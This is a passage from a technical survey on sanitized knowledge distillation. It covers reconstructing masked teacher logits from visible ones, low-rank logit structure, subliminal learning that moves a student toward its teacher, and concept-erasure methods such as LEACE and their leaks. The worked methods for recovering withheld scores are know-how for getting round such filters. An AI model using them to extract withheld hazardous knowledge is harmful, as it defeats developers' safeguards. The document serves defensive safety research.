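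The inequality sets an upper limit on what a student can learn from the teacher's signal, and a real student may learn less. It does not limit what the student's starting weights or the permitted text reveal.

Independence would therefore be enough, but masking rarely achieves it, because a language model does not compute its logits separately from one another.

### Recovering a masked score

Let $W$ be the output head, with one row $w_v$ for each token, and let $h$ be the last hidden state, a vector of $d$ numbers. The logits are then

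$$z=Wh,\qquad z_v=w_v\cdot h$$

The vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, while $d$ is usually a few thousand. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) pointed out that if we stack the logits for many contexts into a table with one row per context, the table's rank is at most $d$. This means that $d$ of its columns are enough to calculate all the others. They were worried that such a model could not represent natural language accurately. The limit also matters to a developer who wants to hide a score, because the other scores may determine it.

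Softmax hides one thing about the logits. Adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities reveal only the gaps between logits:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(u)}=z_v-z_u=(w_v-w_u)\cdot h$$

Masking a token and renormalizing the rest preserves these gaps. In the following example, the hidden state is $h=(3,1)$, and the developer masks token D.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Logit | Teacher's probability | After masking D |
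|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.089 | 0.259 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.242 | 0.705 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0.657 | masked |

Someone who knows the rows of $W$ can recover the teacher's preferred answer, D, exactly from the last column of probabilities alone, even though the mask removed it. The logarithm of 0.705/0.259 is 1, so C's logit is 1 above A's. Their rows differ by (0, 1), so the second number in $h$ is 1. The logarithm of 0.705/0.035 is 3, and the rows of C and B differ by (1, 0), so the first number in $h$ is 3. D's logit is therefore $2\times 3-1\times 1=5$, and its probability before masking was 0.657.

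The calculation works whenever the differences between the visible rows span all $d$ dimensions. That takes at least $d+1$ visible tokens, because $K$ tokens provide only $K-1$ independent gaps. Recovering one particular score can take fewer. It is enough that the masked row minus some visible row is a combination of the visible differences. In the example,

$$w_D-w_C=(w_C-w_B)-2(w_C-w_A)$$

so D's logit exceeds C's by $3-2\times 1=1$, and there is no need to work out $h$ at all.

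### What small K withholds

If the developer stores only tokens A and C, the one remaining gap shows that the second number in $h$ is 1 but leaves the first unknown. Both $h=(3,1)$ and $h=(0,1)$ produce the same stored probabilities, but D's logit is 1 above C's in the first case and 2 below it in the second.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, tested this limit on seven downloadable teachers from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with hidden states of 2,048 to 8,192 numbers. At 64 positions per teacher, they tried to rebuild the full distribution from $K$ renormalized probabilities and the teacher's output head. With $K=d+1$, the median KL divergence between the rebuilt and true distributions was below $10^{-6}$ for all seven teachers. It first fell below that level at $K=d+1$ for the three Qwen3 teachers and at $K=d$ for the two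 Llama teachers. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the one-token difference to reading a cutoff from a very steep curve. They could not test smaller values of $K$ on Gemma, whose logits pass through an additional nonlinear function.

Qwen3-8B therefore needs 4,097 visible tokens. The published top-K settings that Khanbayov and Kurban collected used $K$ between 10 and 128, which was 14 to about 500 times too small for the teachers involved. The 256 logits that Google DeepMind samples for Gemma 3 would also be below the lowest of the seven thresholds, 2,049.

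Pipelines that use the full vocabulary, such as those for DeepSeek-V4 and Beam, are on the other side of the threshold. With the dimensions in the *OPRD* experiments, masking 1,000 tokens would leave about 150,000 visible scores to determine 1,536 unknowns. If the pipeline stores hidden states and masks only the rebuilt logits, anyone with the stored states and the output head can calculate the masked scores directly.

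A small $K$ prevents exact reconstruction, but it doesn't make the signal independent of the hazard. With 256 tokens there are still 255 constraints on the hidden state, which may be enough to guess it well if the teacher's hidden states tend to follow recognizable patterns. Rounding, however, makes reconstruction harder. When Khanbayov and Kurban stored hidden states at 8 bits per number and rebuilt the logits, the error was about 0.0002 for a real teacher, nearly seven orders of magnitude larger than for an artificial one. Real output heads can evidently amplify small errors, so reconstruction in practice may need more visible scores than the algebra requires.

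The threshold also applies to each position separately. A student trains on millions of positions, each with a different set of stored tokens, and fits one set of weights to all of them. It might learn how the teacher behaves even if no single position provides enough information to calculate the teacher's hidden state there.

### How free the student is

The number of visible tokens also affects how much the student can vary while still matching the teacher. A loss that drops a token can constrain that token's logit only indirectly, through the output head and the hidden state of $d'$ numbers that all the student's logits share. With $K$ visible tokens, the loss constrains at most $K-1$ directions of that hidden state. When $K=64$ and $d'=2{,}048$, it leaves at least 1,985 directions free at each position.

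Khanbayov and Kurban measured the effect with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as the student. They calculated how the student's hidden state would have to change to alter the total probability of the missing tokens, and what share of that change lay in the free directions. The share was 0.32 with 64 visible tokens, 0.17 with 256 and 0.0027 with 1,024. A developer who masks a short list of tokens and keeps the rest of a large vocabulary will normally leave no free directions. The student's hidden state then has to reflect the teacher's visible preferences, and only the masked tokens' own rows of the output head remain free.

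When $K$ is small, the freedom reduces the student's quality. In another experiment with $K=256$, a student distilled from Llama 3.1 8B gave 7.8% of its probability to tokens outside the stored list, compared with 2.2% for the teacher and 4.7% for a student trained on the full vocabulary. The surplus went mostly to common word fragments such as "re" and "un", so it looks like noise rather than a recovered secret. The freedom at one position also doesn't carry over to the whole network, because the free directions vary from position to position. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that with 64 visible tokens and a width of 2,048, no direction is free at every position once there are about 33 positions.

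### Learning the masked token's row

The reconstruction of D used D's row in the teacher's output head, which the student does not receive. The visible probabilities contain no information about that row unless the developer masks D only in flagged contexts, in which case the student can learn about the row from D's probabilities in the other contexts.

It doesn't need to know $W$ to do this. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the log-ratios of $d$ output probabilities to a reference are a linear transformation of the hidden state. Unless the transformation loses a dimension, these log-ratios determine the hidden state. The gap between D and C is then a linear combination of the visible gaps, with the same coefficients in every context. In the example, two contexts in which D is visible, with hidden states (1, 0) and (0,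 1), are enough to find the coefficients.

| Context | C's logit minus A's | C's logit minus B's | D's logit minus C's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked, $h=(1,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unmasked, $h=(0,1)$ | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Masked, $h=(3,1)$ | 1 | 3 | hidden |

The first two lines show that the last column equals the second gap minus twice the first. In the masked context this gives $3-2=1$, so D's logit is again 1 above C's.

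This makes ordinary words harder to hide than unusual names. The developer has to leave ordinary words visible in most contexts, and the student can learn their rows from those contexts. The developer can mask a distinctive single-token name everywhere if the student never needs it.

Even then, the student may learn most of what it needs to recover the name's score later. Let $G_T$ be the matrix of visible row differences for the teacher and $G_S$ the same matrix for the student. If the student matches every visible gap, then $G_T h_T=G_S h_S$. If $G_T$ also has rank $d$, we can solve for the teacher's hidden state:

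$$h_T=G_T^{+}G_S\,h_S$$

where $G_T^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which undoes multiplication by $G_T$. The teacher's masked score, measured relative to a visible one, is then a linear function of the student's hidden state. The student may never produce the name because its own row for the name is untrained. But someone who fine-tunes the student would only have to learn one new row of the output head, so the student could pass a question test and still have a head start in a relearning test.

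Real students will not match every gap. A student with a narrower hidden state than its teacher generally cannot do so, and gradient descent may not find a match even where one exists. The student's hidden state receives its training signal through the output head:

$$\nabla_{h_S}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{v\notin H}\bigl(\tilde p_S(v)-\tilde p_T(v)\bigr)\,w_v$$

where $w_v$ is now the student's row for token $v$ and $H$ is the set of masked tokens. Masking D removes one term of this sum and leaves the rest. However, the sum also compresses tens of thousands of corrections into $d'$ numbers. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured the loss in five families of language models on ordinary web text and found that 95 to 99% of the gradient's norm disappeared at this step. They also trained a network on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. The network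 was large enough to represent the language perfectly, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 it failed to learn the pattern at any learning rate they tried. These models trained on correct tokens and not on soft labels, which give a different gradient. Still, the results suggest that a student may extract considerably less than the algebra allows.

### Regularities across whole contexts

Skipping a flagged position removes every score there, which leaves no differences between scores from which to calculate the missing ones. But a teacher's predictions in one context are related to its predictions in others.

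Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied these relations with a much larger table. Each row is a "history", the beginning of a text. Each column is a pair made up of a "future" $f$, which continues the history, and a candidate next token $v$. The entry is the token's log probability after both, minus the average over the vocabulary:

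$$L(h,(f,v))=\log p(v\mid h,f)-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{u}\log p(u\mid h,f)$$

In this formula, $h$ stands for the history, not the hidden state. The softmax bottleneck limits the rank of such a table only when there is a single future, but Golowich and colleagues found that the table is also close to low-rank with thousands of futures.

If a table has exactly low rank, its missing entries may follow from the visible ones. Suppose the rank is 1, a harmless history has scores of 2 and 6 after two futures, and a flagged history has a score of 3 after the first future. Its score after the second must be 9, because the rows of a rank-1 table are multiples of each other. In general, let $P$ contain harmless histories with harmless futures, $Q$ harmless histories with flagged futures, and $R$ flagged histories with harmless futures. If $P$ has the same rank as the whole table, the missing block of flagged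 histories with flagged futures is $RP^{+}Q$. A developer could therefore skip every position where a flagged future follows a flagged history and still leave enough data to reconstruct the teacher's predictions there. If the developer skips everything that follows a flagged history, $R$ is also missing and this calculation is impossible.

Real tables have only approximately low rank, so the size of the error matters. Golowich and colleagues measured it in two ways. One uses singular values, which show how much of a table each additional rank accounts for. The $i$-th singular value was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ slightly above one half for most models and about 0.536 for OLMo-7B, an open language model. The sum of the squared values, $\sum_i i^{-2\alpha}$, converges only when $\alpha$ is above one half. A fixed rank can therefore achieve a given relative error for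 tables of any size when $\alpha$ is above one half, but below that the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table.

The other measure converts each block of approximated scores back into probabilities and averages the KL divergence from the model's true distributions. This error also fell as a power of the rank, and the pattern was much the same in tables with 2 to 16 times fewer entries. The structure comes from training. In OLMo-1B before any training, $\alpha$ was about 0.374, and the low-rank pattern emerged early in pretraining.

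Some of this regularity may come from language itself. Yang and colleagues supposed that natural language has a high rank. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested this by counting which tokens follow about 84,000 strings in the training text of the Pythia language models. Logits of rank 2,560 fitted those frequencies much better than even the largest Pythia model. Izzo leaves open whether this would hold for many more strings.

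Golowich and colleagues also found that mostly the same combinations of histories still approximate one another when randomly shuffled tokens replace ordinary futures. They then generated continuations of a text by combining the logits the model produced after unrelated texts, which suggests that filtering prompts one at a time may not fully control what a model reveals.

Both measures are averages, which limits what this evidence shows about sanitization. The main experiments used passages from Wikipedia and only the 50 most likely tokens for each future. A rare laboratory procedure would add almost nothing to the average error, so an approximation could be very accurate on average and still miss the procedure entirely. Low rank makes it plausible that harmless contexts reveal something about a flagged one, but it doesn't show that they reveal the hazardous part.

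### A guarantee for learning from logits

In a later paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, the same researchers (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proved that low rank makes a model learnable. Their algorithm can query the teacher for its full next-token logits after any text. If the teacher's table is within an average error $\varepsilon$ of rank $d$, the algorithm produces a model whose distribution over whole texts is close to the teacher's. Its running time and error bound are both polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the texts.

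Some teachers are practical to learn only if their logits are shared, not just their text. Even a model of rank 2 can encode a noisy parity problem, in which the learner has to discover which hidden bits determine an answer that is sometimes wrong. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem from samples alone.

The guarantee does not yet apply to real language models. It requires the error to fall as $1/d^{C}$, where $d$ is the rank and $C$ is a sufficiently large constant. Golowich and colleagues measured the average absolute difference between true and approximated entries on OLMo2-1B and found that it fell only as about $1/d^{0.1}$. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. However, a simplified version of the algorithm produced readable sentences when they applied it, with a rank of 4,000, to a model trained on children's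 stories.

A sanitized teacher would also violate the theorem's assumptions, since it would refuse some requests and return altered logits for others. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a student can recover what the developer removed. Because of the theorem, though, it is unsafe to assume that the remaining logits are too complicated to learn from.

### Why a student moves toward its teacher

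Reconstruction treats learning as solving equations, while a separate line of theory examines how a training step changes the student's weights. Cloud and colleagues, who described subliminal learning in 2025, proved that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher tends to move in the teacher's direction, whatever text it trains on.

Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta_T$ the small change that training made to the teacher. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per logit and one column per weight, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each logit. On the distillation text, the teacher's logits therefore differ from the starting model's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student minimizes half the squared difference from the teacher's logits, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights by

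$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

The inner product of the two changes, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, is

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

This holds for any distillation text. If the teacher's change was one small gradient step on a hazardous task, $\Delta_T=-\beta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, the student's step changes the loss on that task by about $-(\eta/\beta)\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2$, so the student either improves at the task or stays the same.

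Deleting logits deletes the corresponding rows of $J$. With $J_M$ for the rows that remain, the inner product becomes

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J_M\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The sum now has fewer squares, but none is negative. For example, a model with two weights and three logits might have the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) in $J$. If $\Delta_T=(0.1,0.2)$, the teacher's logits rise by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the inner product is $0.26\eta$. Masking the third logit reduces the inner product to $0.10\eta$. The student's step is then $\eta(0.4,0.3)$, which raises the third logit by $0.6\eta$ although the loss excludes that logit.

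The argument also works for the KL loss when the developer drops tokens from both models' softmax. The inner product is then $\eta$ times the variance of the teacher's visible logit changes, weighted by the visible tokens' renormalized probabilities and summed over positions, so it cannot be negative either. If the developer instead zeroes a token or subtracts from its logit, the edited target would differ from the student's output even if the teacher had learned nothing. This difference adds an extra term to the student's step, so the sign of the inner product is no longer certain.

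### When the inner product is zero

The theorem permits zero transfer. In the example, suppose training changed only the teacher's second weight and the developer left only the first logit visible. That logit doesn't depend on the second weight, so $J_M\Delta_T=0$ and the student's weights don't change. To a first approximation, the hazardous training hasn't affected the visible signal, as the data-processing inequality requires. In this theory, masking works when it removes every logit that the hazardous training changed on the distillation text, and those logits need not belong to tokens that name the hazard.

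*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* works out the case of a network with two sets of outputs computed from the same internal features. The teacher learns a task through one set, and the student matches only the other. After a single small step for each, the change in the student's task logits is

$$\Delta z\approx \eta\,\eta_T\,MM^{\top}(-\nabla_z\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}),\qquad M=W_z\,\mathcal{K}\,W_m^{\top}$$

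Here $\eta_T$ is the teacher's learning rate, and $W_z$ and $W_m$ are the output matrices for the task and the matched outputs. The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much a weight update on the distillation input changes the network's features on the task input. A matrix of the form $MM^{\top}$ is positive semi-definite, so it can weaken or block the teacher's direction but never reverse it. Its rank is at most the number of matched outputs, and it is zero if $\mathcal{K}$ is zero. Experiments on a small digit classifier agree with the predicted effects of the shared start and the number of outputs.

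The same analysis calls a language model's vocabulary a "lossless" channel because it has many more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions. That is probably too strong. The argument treats the rows of the output head as random, but Khanbayov and Kurban cite earlier work showing that training pulls them toward a common direction. Such a head can transmit every hidden-state direction in principle but still transmit some very weakly.

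### From one step to real training

The theorem concerns a small first step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that doesn't guarantee alignment over a whole training run. A larger change in the teacher initially gives the student a clearer signal, but over many steps it can reduce the share of the change that the student recovers.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that the alignment in a digit classifier was positive on about 78% of steps but very weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* explains such a pattern by splitting each step into a positive semi-definite part that accumulates and disturbances that it assumes average out over time. That assumption is reasonable for the digit-classifier experiment.

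A positive inner product also doesn't ensure that a particular behavior transfers. Suppose the teacher's change is (1, 1), the visible logit has the row (1, 0) and the masked logit has the row (−1, 2). The teacher's masked logit rises by 1. The student's step is $\eta(1,0)$, which has a positive inner product with the teacher's change but lowers the student's masked logit by $\eta$. If the teacher learned the hazard and many other things over many steps, the student could move toward the teacher overall without acquiring the hazard.

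The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately. This rescaling can make the inner product negative. Suppose $\Delta_T=(2,1)$ and the only visible row is $(1,-1)$. The plain step is $\eta(1,-1)$, and its inner product with $\Delta_T$ is $\eta$. Multiplying the second weight's step by 10 changes the inner product to $-8\eta$.

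Yet in practice, subliminal learning appears with the Adam optimizer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect in students trained with Adam but not in those trained with plain gradient descent, though both reached a similarly low loss, in experiments on three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The effect also appeared only with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and not when the researchers trained all the weights. The theorem doesn't predict or explain these results by itself, so it is a poor basis for estimating how much a language model will leak.

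The theorem also doesn't cover models with different starting weights. The student's step would then depend on its own Jacobian and on every difference between the two models' outputs. Most of those differences have nothing to do with the hazard, so the inner product could have either sign. If the models also differ in size, as in most distillation meant to save computing costs, their weights don't correspond and there is no inner product to calculate. Different starting weights remove this particular reason to expect a leak, but the visible logits can still contain the information, and only experiments can show whether differently initialized language models learn it.

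## Erasing concepts from hidden states: proofs and probe tests

A developer who erases a concept from hidden states can prove that no linear predictor will recover it from them, a guarantee that masking logits rarely provides. But the proof doesn't cover a student network, which is nonlinear. Its value in distillation also depends on which label the developer used to define the concept and on what the student can infer from the text.

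### Linear guardedness

Suppose the developer labels each hidden state $h$ with $z = 1$ where the text concerns the withheld subject and $z = 0$ elsewhere. A linear predictor estimates the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) call the hidden states linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and the logistic loss used to train most simple classifiers.

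They proved that the property is equivalent to conditions that are much easier to check, including these two:

$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid z=1]=\mathbb{E}[h\mid z=0]\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Cov}(h_i,z)=0\ \text{ for every coordinate } i$$

The marked and unmarked hidden states have the same average, so no single coordinate of the hidden state is correlated with the label.

If both classes have the same average hidden state, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every hidden state with its class average cannot increase the predictor's loss. When the averages are equal, this replacement makes every hidden state the same vector, so the predictor gives the same answer everywhere and does no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if a constant guess is optimal under the logistic loss, the derivative of the loss with respect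 to the predictor's weights is zero at that guess. This derivative is proportional to the difference between the class averages, so the averages must be equal.

The covariance condition applies to each coordinate separately. So if a student in feature distillation matches ten layers and the developer has linearly guarded each one, the ten hidden states joined into one vector are also linearly guarded.

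### The LEACE formula

An affine function $r(h)=Ph+b$ guards the label exactly when $P$ maps the covariance between hidden state and label to zero. Many functions do this, including one that turns every hidden state into the same vector. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance:

$$r(h)=h-A^{+}\,\Pi\,A\,(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state. The matrix $A$ whitens the data, rescaling them so that every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates correlate. $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened data vary with the label, and $A^{+}$ reverses the whitening. LEACE therefore finds the part of each hidden state that lies along the concept, converts it back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

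For a yes-or-no label there is only one such direction. With $\delta$ for the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the formula becomes

$$r(h)=h-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

In a two-dimensional example, the data are already centered and whitened, so $\mu=0$ and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. The marked texts make up 4% of the sample, and their average minus the average of the rest is $\delta=(3,4)$. For a marked text with the hidden state (5, 5), the fraction is $(3\times5+4\times5)/(3^2+4^2)=1.4$. LEACE subtracts 1.4 times (3, 4), or (4.2, 5.6), leaving (0.8, −0.6). The averages of the marked and unmarked texts, originally (2.88, 3.84) and (−0.12, −0.16), both become (0, 0).

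Whitening matters when coordinates are correlated. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and only the first has a different average in marked texts. A simpler eraser would set the first coordinate to zero, for a mean squared change of 1. LEACE instead sets it to 0.8 times the second coordinate, for a mean squared change of 0.36. That value is the best linear estimate of the first coordinate from the second, whose average doesn't vary with the label.

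Belrose and colleagues tested the formula on short biographies processed by BERT, with the subject's gender as the concept. Linear classifiers trained to find gender in the erased vectors did no better than chance, while the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Before erasure, the profession classifier recognized men and women of the same profession at different rates, with a typical gap of 0.198. Erasure reduced this gap to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. A predictor trained on erased vectors can evidently regain part of the behavior that erasure suppressed. This is a concern for distillation because the student also trains on the erased vectors.

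### Scrubbing every layer

If the developer edits the hidden states while the teacher is running, erasers fitted to the unedited model may no longer work, because each edit changes the inputs to all later layers. Belrose and colleagues solve this with concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser to the first layer, apply it, run the edited states through to the second layer, fit the next eraser there, and continue this way to the last layer.

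They tried this on the LLaMA and Pythia language models, using parts of speech, such as noun and verb, as the concept. The table gives the models' average loss on ordinary text in bits per byte, where lower is better. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions as the erasers did. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | Parts of speech removed | Token frequencies only |
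|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing made Pythia 12B worse than a predictor that ignores the context. The control shows that deleting a few directions does little harm in itself, so the damage comes from how heavily the models rely on parts of speech. Scrubbing a narrow hazard should do much less damage, since most text has nothing to do with it, but these experiments don't measure that. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts.

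The choice of eraser also matters. On LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss to 1.73, while SAL, an earlier method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised it to 3.24. INLP, another predecessor, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses. In BERT, with 18 parts of speech, INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left the concept partly readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

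### Patterns that equal averages miss

In one example, a hidden state takes four values with equal probability. The concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is an exclusive-or pattern, so the two coordinates together determine the concept, but neither predicts it alone. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the data are already linearly guarded and LEACE returns them unchanged. A student can still recover the concept by using two ordinary neurons to compute $|h_1+h_2|$, which is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

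*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that even a linear layer followed by a softmax can expose such a pattern. It proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if the layer has only two output classes, its decisions reveal no more about the concept than a linear predictor could already extract. This guarantee fails with more classes. For example, the layer could have four classes, one for each quadrant of the plane, with the weights (3, 3), (−3, 3), (−3, −3) and (3, −3). At the point (1, 1), the four logits are 6, 0, −6 and 0, and the softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.995. The total probability of the first and third classes is then 0.995 wherever the concept is present and 0.005 wherever it is absent. A linear predictor can therefore extract the concept from the probabilities, but not from the hidden states or the logits.

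This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which concerns total information. Linear guardedness limits only what linear predictors can extract. The hidden states already contained the full bit of information about the concept, and the softmax only let a linear predictor extract it.

The result matters to developers who store the teacher's last hidden states and rebuild the logits from them. The output head and softmax form a predictor with more than 100,000 classes, so erasing a concept from the stored states doesn't guarantee that the concept is missing from the soft labels. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a leaking predictor exists, but they don't prove that a trained output head leaks.

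The guarantee for linear predictors holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser, and it doesn't cover every way of using a linear score. Suppose an erased coordinate is always 0 in unmarked texts, while in marked texts it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a rule that flags every text with a score above 0.5 catches 75% of the marked texts with no false alarms. Training with a convex loss would not find this rule, because the −3s cancel out the 1s.

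### The cost of nonlinear erasure

Guarding against nonlinear predictors requires the erased states to be statistically independent of the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim for this in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the hidden state and functions of the label. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the hidden state and the label are independent. In the exclusive-or example, the product $h_1h_2$ varies with the label, so HSIC would detect the pattern that LEACE misses.

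The Obliviator method trains a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output related to the original hidden state. It then rearranges the result so that useful information is easier to preserve, and repeats both steps. The last part of the concept takes longest to remove. On biographies processed by BERT, gender probe accuracy fell from 99.4% to 70% in 22 seconds, but going from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

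Erasure removes more useful information when that information is closely tied to the erased concept. Akbari and colleagues erased the race associated with a tweet's dialect and measured how well a classifier could still tell happy tweets from sad ones. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, with the opposite share among sad tweets. The table compares the classifier's accuracy before erasure with its accuracy once the best race probe had fallen to 55% accuracy.

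| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

When sentiment and dialect were unrelated, erasure lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 80%, it lowered accuracy by almost 15 points and left the classifier not far above guessing. Hazardous biology probably resembles the 80% case, since it overlaps heavily with the biology a student model should learn.

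The experiments also show that a failed probe can be misleading. When Akbari and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method that erased in a single step, neural-network probes scored at chance, as if erasure had succeeded. But a support vector machine, a different kind of nonlinear classifier, identified gender about 80% of the time. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had been there throughout, but in a form that was hard for those probes to learn. They therefore report the best of ten probes for each result. A student model that trains for much longer than a probe might also find such information.

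*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder to preserve more of the useful information. An encoder turns the hidden state into an erased code, and a decoder rebuilds the original hidden state from the code and the concept's label. The label supplies the concept, so the code only needs to carry everything else. A second loss term penalizes dependence between the code and the concept, measured by HSIC. The paper proves that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, the code keeps as much of the other information as possible.

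On BERT representations of biographies, their method kept about 74% accuracy on professions when gender probes were near chance, at around 56% accuracy. Obliviator kept about 56% accuracy on professions, or 61% when it could use profession labels during erasure. This suggests that much of the measured accuracy loss comes from the erasure method rather than from an unavoidable conflict between erasing gender and preserving profession.

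Training may not reach the theorem's ideal conditions. The theorem also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. This assumption fails for a hazard within biology, because a text about the hazard is also about biology.

The decoder can be used to edit stored states. Simai and colleagues tested this on the final hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model. They decoded each state with the label "non-toxic" instead of "toxic" and added the resulting difference to the original state. The average toxicity of the model's continuations fell from 0.163 to 0.074, while their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 3.81. A stronger edit lowered toxicity to 0.018 but raised perplexity to 6.86. A developer who rebuilds logits from stored hidden states could apply the same kind of edit, although this test covered only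 toxicity, which is more a style than a body of knowledge.

### Leakage within a subject

A developer may want the student to recognize biology but not its hazardous parts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) stud ­ied this kind of conflict in medical images, where a hospital shares a model's hidden states for one diagnosis and wants to hide another attribute. It found that making the overall averages equal can still leave differences within each diagnosis.

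The same can happen with text. In this invented example, 80% of hazardous texts and 20% of harmless texts are about biology. The table gives the average value of one coordinate after erasure.

| | Biology | Other subjects | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Harmless | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Hazardous and harmless texts have the same overall average on this coordinate, so it passes LEACE's test. But within biology, hazardous texts average 2 and harmless ones 5. A student that takes the text as input can detect that the topic is biology and use this difference to tell the two apart.

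The developer could instead require equal averages within each subject, but that conflicts with the overall requirement. Let $m_1$ be the average hidden state for biology and $m_0$ for other subjects, with hazardous and harmless texts now equal within each. If $\pi_1$ is the share of hazardous texts about biology and $\pi_0$ the share of harmless ones, the overall averages differ by

$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0)$$

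This is zero only if hazardous texts are no more likely than others to be about biology, or if $m_1=m_0$, in which case the student gets no linear signal about biology either. He and colleagues proved that the two requirements are incompatible in this way for any two related yes-or-no labels. They propose a version of LEACE that equalizes the averages only within groups. The hidden states then still reveal the subject, and therefore that hazards are more common in biology, but no linear predictor can extract any further information about the hazard on the data used to fit the eraser.

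They tested both versions on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the permitted diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to hide. After ordinary LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack that ignored the diagnosis did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, which would normally suggest that erasure had worked. The group-based version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE and leaked a similar amount within groups. For distillation, the group-based version seems the better choice when the student needs the wider subject, but the developer then has to label both the subject and the hazard.

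Another way to preserve task accuracy is to separate the task from the concept before erasing the concept. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, first transform the hidden states so that removing the concept disturbs the task less. On a version of the biography task, LEACE alone reduced accuracy for the worst-served group from 78.8% to 59.5%, but accuracy was 81.6% when the transformation was applied first. Linear probes could recover little of the concept in either case. The transformation requires task labels, so a developer distilling a general-purpose model would have to decide which of its many tasks to protect.

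### What the label leaves out

An eraser can only remove what its labels describe. Erasing a label such as "this text concerns subject X" makes texts with and without the label look alike on average, but hazardous knowledge lies mostly in the differences between texts on that subject, such as which ingredient comes first or which temperature works.

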